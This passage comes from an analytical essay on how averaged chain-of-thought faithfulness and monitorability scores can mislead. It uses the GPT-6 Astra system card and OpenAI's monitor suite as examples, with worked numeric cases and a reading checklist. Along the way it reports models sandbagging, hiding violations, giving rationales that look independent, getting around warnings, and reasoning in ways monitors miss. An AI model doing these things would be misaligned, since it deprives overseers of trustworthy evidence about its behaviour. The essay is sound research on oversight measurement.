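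The models' ranking on the average also reverses for one kind of hint. When the hint was information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. If the six kinds of hint count equally, the published averages imply that Claude averaged about 22% on the other five and R1 about 43%. R1 therefore leads unless unauthorised information makes up roughly half or more of the mix. Someone worried mainly about models exploiting such information would rank Claude above R1.

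Harder questions lowered the scores too. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude's score was 44% lower than on MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower, both in relative terms. Whatever the reason, a study with more hard questions would report a lower average for the same model.

### OpenAI's monitorability suite

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a broader set of averages and introduces 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, one model, the monitor, tries to predict something about another model's behaviour. OpenAI sorts the evaluations into three types. Intervention evaluations change something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor predicts whether the change affected the other model's answer. Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, and the monitor predicts which steps the other model took, such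 as which theorem it applied. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts whether the output has some measurable property, such as whether it exploits a flaw in how the task is graded.

The main score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. The score also doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it suits comparisons between tasks better than the F1 scores in *FaithCoT-Bench*.

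It still has an intercept that can vary. Suppose some reasoning makes the truth obvious to the monitor and the rest gives it no information, so the monitor flags a fixed share of the rest regardless of what the model did. These constructed values follow from the formula.

| Share of reasoning that is informative | Score if the monitor flags 50% of the rest | Score if it flags 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
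| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Completely uninformative reasoning scores 0.25 in an environment with a suspicious monitor and 0.05 in one with a trusting monitor. The difference shrinks as the reasoning becomes more informative, so the environments also have different loadings.

OpenAI then averages across evaluations. The weight each environment gets depends on whether the average is taken over environments or over evaluations. An evaluation spread over four environments would get 17% of the weight if the 24 environments counted equally, but 8% if the 13 evaluations did. Different papers may also average scores computed with different formulas. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) takes six evaluations from the suite and reports the square root of g-mean² for the outcome-property ones and the true positive rate alone for the process ones. A monitor that is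 right on 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases scores 0.64 on g-mean² and 0.80 on the other two metrics.

A related score for interventions has a more serious problem, because a monitor that flags runs at random scores higher on tasks where hints have less effect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of successful runs that the monitor flags by the share that the intervention must have caused. Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate from 20% to 50%. At least 60% of the successes with the hint are then due to it, and a monitor that flags 45% of all successes with the hint scores 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. But a monitor that flags 10% of successes at random scores 0.125 on a task where hints cause 80% of successes and 0.50 on a task where they cause 20%.

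### Which cases the average leaves out

An intervention evaluation can only test whether a monitor notices an effect if there was one, so the suite drops questions where the intervention didn't make the target behaviour more common. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* how this filter went wrong. They run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and originally kept every question where the behaviour was more common with the intervention. About half the questions with no real effect pass that test by chance. In one of their simulations, 90% of questions have no effect and 10% have a large one, so the old rule would keep roughly 45 questions with no effect for every 10 with a real one.

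Noise of this kind produced a false trend during one large training run, when OpenAI's score for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) appeared to fall. The model had largely stopped sandbagging on those questions, so the monitor was marked down for failing to detect sandbagging that wasn't there.

Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to choose the questions and the other 12 to score them. A question qualifies if its effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero in the 18 runs and still positive in the 12. Too few questions qualify in the later part of the training run to report results for it.

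The new rule is a clear improvement, but it narrows what the average describes. With 18 runs, an intervention that raises the target behaviour from 20% to 50% has an effect almost exactly at the limit, so the question will qualify only about half the time. The average therefore mostly covers questions where the influence is strong. It also covers different questions for different models, because a hint that sways one model may not sway another.

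Whole environments can also drop out of the average. OpenAI doesn't report an intervention evaluation if fewer than 10% of its questions show an effect, or any other evaluation with fewer than three positive cases. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses g-mean² with a cut-off of 5% for interventions. An intervention environment where 7% of cases show an effect would therefore count towards that paper's average but not OpenAI's.

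### Monitorability without faithfulness

A high monitorability score doesn't show that reasoning is faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 and leaves that step out of a long multiplication. Its reasoning doesn't fully report the calculation, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Conversely, reasoning may contain everything relevant in a form the monitor can't understand, which Guan and colleagues call a failure of legibility.

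OpenAI cares about faithfulness only so far as it affects monitorability. Guan and colleagues argue that full faithfulness is more than safety monitoring requires and is hard or impossible to measure. Measuring monitorability instead makes averages easier to interpret, because true positive and true negative rates compare a monitor's verdicts with labels for what the model did. "The monitor caught 80% of these cases" describes results on the suite, so it can be interpreted without a latent variable or an invariance test.

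The difficulty returns when someone treats the average as a measure of how monitorable a model is in general. Noticing a theorem, a hint and a plan to cheat may be separate abilities with no common variable behind them, in which case the average summarizes only those tasks. If there is a common variable, the environments may still reflect it with different intercepts and loadings, as in the table of suspicious and trusting monitors.

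### What recent system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document published with the model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 2025 suite and three environments added since. Averaged across evaluations, a monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, although the gap narrowed at greater lengths. A monitor given everything also did worse at most lengths, while a monitor given only actions and outputs did better.

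The card charts the scores, and its findings by environment are more informative than the average. The table covers the monitor that saw only the reasoning and compares the two models at similar reasoning lengths.

| Environment | Astra compared with Sol | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Lower, even when the reasoning is long | The intervention shifts the answers, but the reasoning gives a rationale that looks independent |
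| Destructive Actions | Lower, even when the reasoning is long | The same |
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | No lower when short; the overall gap largely closes when long | Astra more often writes little or nothing |
| ShadeArena | Slightly lower when short; the overall gap largely closes when long | The same |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | Lower when short, slightly higher when long | Mostly where the monitor draws the line; some innocent reasoning by Sol looked suspicious |
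| Confirmation Consent | Slightly higher when long | Few positive cases; the monitor and the grader often disagreed |

In the last two rows, OpenAI attributes much of the difference to the monitor or the grader, which is DIF between models. An average that includes these environments therefore partly compares how the monitor treats each model. The better results from actions have a similar weakness. In ShadeArena, Astra scored higher because it hid a violation less skilfully than Sol, and OpenAI says this didn't reflect a weaker intent to hide it.

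Comparing models at matched lengths serves a different purpose from comparing them as people use them. At medium reasoning effort, Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower in almost every environment. Someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs this unmatched comparison, because in practice the monitor won't have the reasoning Astra leaves out. The matched comparison helps a researcher find out why the scores are lower.

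Lower monitorability can affect other evidence in the same card. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks and used a monitor to detect misaligned behaviour from their reasoning. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour, the flags overstate the improvement. Ignoring false alarms, the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was 47% of its rate for Sol, for example 37% against 80%. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall in flags. OpenAI lists the limits of monitoring among its caveats, and it has other evidence that depends mainly on what the models did. In one test, Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

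The card also reports controllability, how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. OpenAI treats high controllability as a warning sign because it makes reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three question sets and for all eight kinds of instruction, so no weighting of the average would reverse it.

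Anthropic announced its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card includes a section on chain-of-thought controllability among its tests of evasive abilities, according to Mowshowitz's guide to the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Controllability is a poor substitute for a faithfulness or monitorability score. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares controllability with monitorability across 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on both the kind of instruction and the evaluation. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could miss even a fairly strong relationship.

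### What each claim needs

The straight-line model shows which claims an average can support. Let η_mg be model m's true faithfulness in domain g, and let w_g be the weight of that domain in the average, with the weights adding up to 1. If the metric has intercept τ_g and loading λ_g in each domain, then, ignoring noise,

average score of model m = Σ w_g × τ_g + Σ w_g × λ_g × η_mg.

The first sum is the same for every model. When we subtract model B's average from model A's, it cancels:

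average of A − average of B = Σ w_g × λ_g × (η_Ag − η_Bg).

The observed gap between two models on the same mix of tasks is therefore a weighted sum of their true gaps on each task, with the loadings acting as extra weights. If the loadings are equal and positive, the observed gap is the true average gap multiplied by a positive constant, so the ranking is right however much the intercepts differ across tasks.

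Equal loadings aren't always necessary either. If A is at least as faithful as B in every domain and more faithful in one, every term in the sum is zero or positive, so A gets the higher average whatever the loadings and weights are. This is why scores by domain are useful. At medium effort, Astra scores lower in almost every environment, so unequal loadings are unlikely to explain OpenAI's overall ranking. When reasoning length is matched, the ranking differs between environments, and the overall ranking depends more on how much each environment counts.

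Other claims also need the intercepts to match. When one model's arithmetic score is compared with its ethics score, different intercepts don't cancel. A change in the mix of tasks causes the same problem when averages are compared over time. Suppose arithmetic and commonsense both have a loading of 0.60, but the intercept is 0.10 in arithmetic and 0.30 in commonsense. A model with a faithfulness of 0.5 in both domains scores 0.40 in arithmetic and 0.60 in commonsense. If a developer's test suite goes from 80% arithmetic and 20% commonsense to the reverse, the average rises from 0.44 to 0.56, although the model hasn't changed.

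Equal intercepts and loadings would make a fixed threshold, such as an average of at least 0.60, mean the same in every domain. To say what level of faithfulness 0.60 represents, the developer also has to know the values of the intercepts and loadings. Finding those values requires calibrating the metric against labelled traces.

| Claim | Needed across domains | Needed across models or versions |
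|---|---|---|
| Model A beats model B in arithmetic | Nothing | The metric works alike in both |
| A beats B on average, same task mix | Equal loadings, unless A leads everywhere | The metric works alike in both |
| One model improved on average, same task mix | Equal loadings, unless it improved everywhere | The metric works alike in both versions |
| One model improved, changed task mix | Equal loadings and intercepts, and both averages recalculated with the same weights | The metric works alike in both versions |
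| A model is more faithful in arithmetic than in ethics | Equal loadings and intercepts | Nothing |
| The average is above a safe threshold | Equal loadings and intercepts, with known values | The metric works alike in every model held to the threshold |

Recalculating with the same weights matters even for a perfect metric. If arithmetic reasoning really is more faithful than ethical reasoning, adding arithmetic questions will raise the average.

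The assumption in the last column is easy to overlook. If the metric's intercepts differ between models, they no longer cancel, and the gap gains an extra term:

Σ w_g × (τ_Ag − τ_Bg).

A judge that is 0.05 more generous to model A in every domain adds 0.05 to A's lead. The choice of judge can matter, since one model ranked first under one of Young's classifiers and seventh under another. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes monitorability as an intrinsic property of the evaluated model, independent of the monitor's abilities, but it calculates the score from one monitor's verdicts. OpenAI's definition, in which monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, is easier to defend. In the Astra card, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models being compared. It might read its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's, which could be tested by repeating the comparison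 with an unrelated monitor.

### A ranking that reverses

The two-domain metric from the opening section has loadings of 0.80 in arithmetic and 0.40 in commonsense, and intercepts of 0.10 and 0.30. Suppose we give two invented models the same tests and weight the domains equally.

| | Arithmetic | Commonsense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, true faithfulness | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Model B, true faithfulness | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
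| Model A, score | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Model B, score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Model B is more faithful on average, but model A gets the higher score. A developer who required an average score of 0.60 would approve A and reject B.

The loadings cause the reversal. A's lead of 0.3 in arithmetic adds 0.24 to its score there, while B's larger lead of 0.4 in commonsense adds only 0.16. Averaging the two scores equally therefore gives true faithfulness in arithmetic twice as much weight as in commonsense. With those weights, true faithfulness would average 0.70 for A and 0.63 for B. The intercepts don't contribute to the reversal, since lowering the commonsense intercept to 0.10 would reduce both averages by 0.10 and leave the gap at 0.04.

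The ranking of these two models reverses whenever the arithmetic loading is more than 1.33 times (0.4 / 0.3) the commonsense loading. That ratio isn't extreme, since the formula for answer options gives an open-answer question twice the loading of a yes-or-no question and 1.25 times that of a question with five options.

If the loadings are known, the developer can compensate by weighting arithmetic one-third and commonsense two-thirds. The averages become 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B, which ranks them correctly. If the loadings aren't known, the developer can still calculate how unequal they would have to be to change the ranking, and report that ratio with it.

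### When a comparable average hides a weak domain

An average can mislead even if the metric works perfectly everywhere. In this constructed example, scores equal true faithfulness in all four domains.

| | Arithmetic | Commonsense | Ethical | Code | Mean | Minimum | Risk-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Model D | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

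The risk weights are 0.1 each for arithmetic and commonsense, and 0.4 each for ethical tasks and code. Model C has the better mean, but its reasoning on ethical questions is almost worthless as evidence. Model D ranks higher on both other summaries.

OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general across its suite, but reported very low monitorability on Scruples, which uses everyday moral disputes to test whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible. If 23 environments scored 0.80 and one scored 0.10, the average would be 0.77, and a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to look further. Chance changes in the answer may explain part of the low Scruples score. They are likely to be most common on closely balanced moral questions, and OpenAI published the score before Guan and colleagues introduced the stricter filter.

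Which summary to use depends on how harm could arise. For accidents in ordinary use, a sensible summary is an average that weights each domain by how often people use the model there and how bad an undetected failure would be. The lowest domain score is better when weakness in one domain could cause unacceptable harm, because good results elsewhere can't compensate for it.

The minimum is sensitive to noise, since the lowest of many estimates is probably low partly by chance. If 24 environments all had a true score of 0.70 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate would be about 0.60 on average, and adding environments would push it lower. The minimum also depends on comparing domains, so it needs equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. With the two-domain metric, model B scores 0.58 in both domains although its faithfulness is 0.6 in arithmetic and 0.7 in commonsense,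 so a researcher couldn't tell from the scores that arithmetic is its weaker domain.

A risk-weighted mean has the same requirements as an ordinary mean, and its weights are distorted if the metric's loadings, or how strongly it responds to faithfulness, differ across domains. If a developer gives ethical tasks 40% of the weight but the metric barely responds to faithfulness there, faithfulness on those tasks will count for much less than 40%. For most purposes, I would rather see the scores for every domain, with a risk-weighted mean beside them.

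### Two defences of averages

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that reasoning can inform safety analysis without being fully faithful. METR sees a chain of thought as a tool the model uses for hard problems and doesn't expect it to list every influence on an answer. It repeated hint tests with clues that varied in how much work they took to use. When a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, the reasoning nearly always showed the model working with it. Even with simpler clues, a detector could often tell from the reasoning that the model had used them.

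A 25% average is weak evidence that reasoning is useless to an overseer. Most hints in such tests are simple enough for a model to follow without writing anything down, whereas a complicated plan may need to appear in the text. OpenAI's results for Astra are consistent with this, since the model doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires.

But METR's argument is also a reason to distrust averages. If reasoning is informative on tasks that require it and much less so on others, an average over both depends on the share of each in the suite. That share changes as models improve, even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of misbehaviour on tasks that require written reasoning and 40% on the rest. If 70% of the tasks require it, the average is 81%. If a newer model can do half of those tasks without reasoning, the average falls to 60%, although neither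 catch rate has changed. This shift is already under way. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

Others defend averages as a way to track change. A developer that runs the same suite on each new model may not know what a score of 0.70 means, but can still notice a fall to 0.55. The derivation supports this, because unequal intercepts cancel when the mix of tasks is fixed, and unequal loadings don't matter if every domain also moves in the same direction. OpenAI has recalculated results for several older models with the new filter, which is the right way to keep a series comparable after changing the method.

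Even with a fixed suite, what the metric measures can change. Rising accuracy lowers the ceiling on scores based on changed answers, as it did for the easy science questions. If a new version's accuracy rises from 60% to 93% without reasoning and from 80% to 97% with it, the ceiling drops from 60% to 10%, and the average will probably fall too.

OpenAI points out that better-behaved models misbehave less often in monitorability suites, which leaves fewer cases for a monitor to detect. With the minimum of three positive cases, the true positive rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a single missed case can look like a large decline. Environments that fall below the minimum drop out of the average, which unintentionally changes the mix of environments. The remedy is to compare two models only on environments that have enough cases for both, as OpenAI does in its charts by environment.

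Tracking the average over time is most useful for spotting possible problems. A fall is a good reason to examine the environments and read some of the traces. OpenAI did this and found that the apparent decline in its sandbagging score was noise and that much of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning. A stable average is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a fall in one domain can cancel a rise in another.

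### A checklist for reading a reported average

The last column applies each question to the monitorability results in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Question | Why it matters | GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim concern a ranking, a level or a trend? | A ranking on one task mix needs the least | A ranking of Astra below Sol |
| Is the score for faithfulness or something else? | Monitorable reasoning can leave steps out | Monitorability |
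| Which tasks are included, and how much does each count? | A changed mix can move the average by itself | The 2025 suite and three later environments, averaged across evaluations |
| Which cases were dropped? | The models may have been scored on different questions | Interventions with an effect on under 10% of questions; other evaluations with under three positive cases |
| Who judged, and was it the same judge for each model? | A judge can favour one model's style | GPT-5.6 Sol for both models, one of which was itself |
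| Does one model lead in every domain? | If so, unequal loadings can't reverse the ranking | Sol leads in almost every environment at medium effort, but not at matched lengths |
| How unequal would the loadings have to be to reverse the ranking? | A ratio near 1 makes the ranking fragile | Readers would need to work it out from the charts |
| Has anyone checked whether the metric works alike across domains and models? | Without a check, part of any gap may come from the metric | OpenAI read individual cases and traced some gaps to the monitor or grader |
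| How many positive cases does each score rest on? | A few cases can create or hide a gap | Very few in Confirmation Consent |
| Which domain is weakest, and what could go wrong there? | A good average can hide it | Patient Opinion and Destructive Actions stay lower even with long reasoning |
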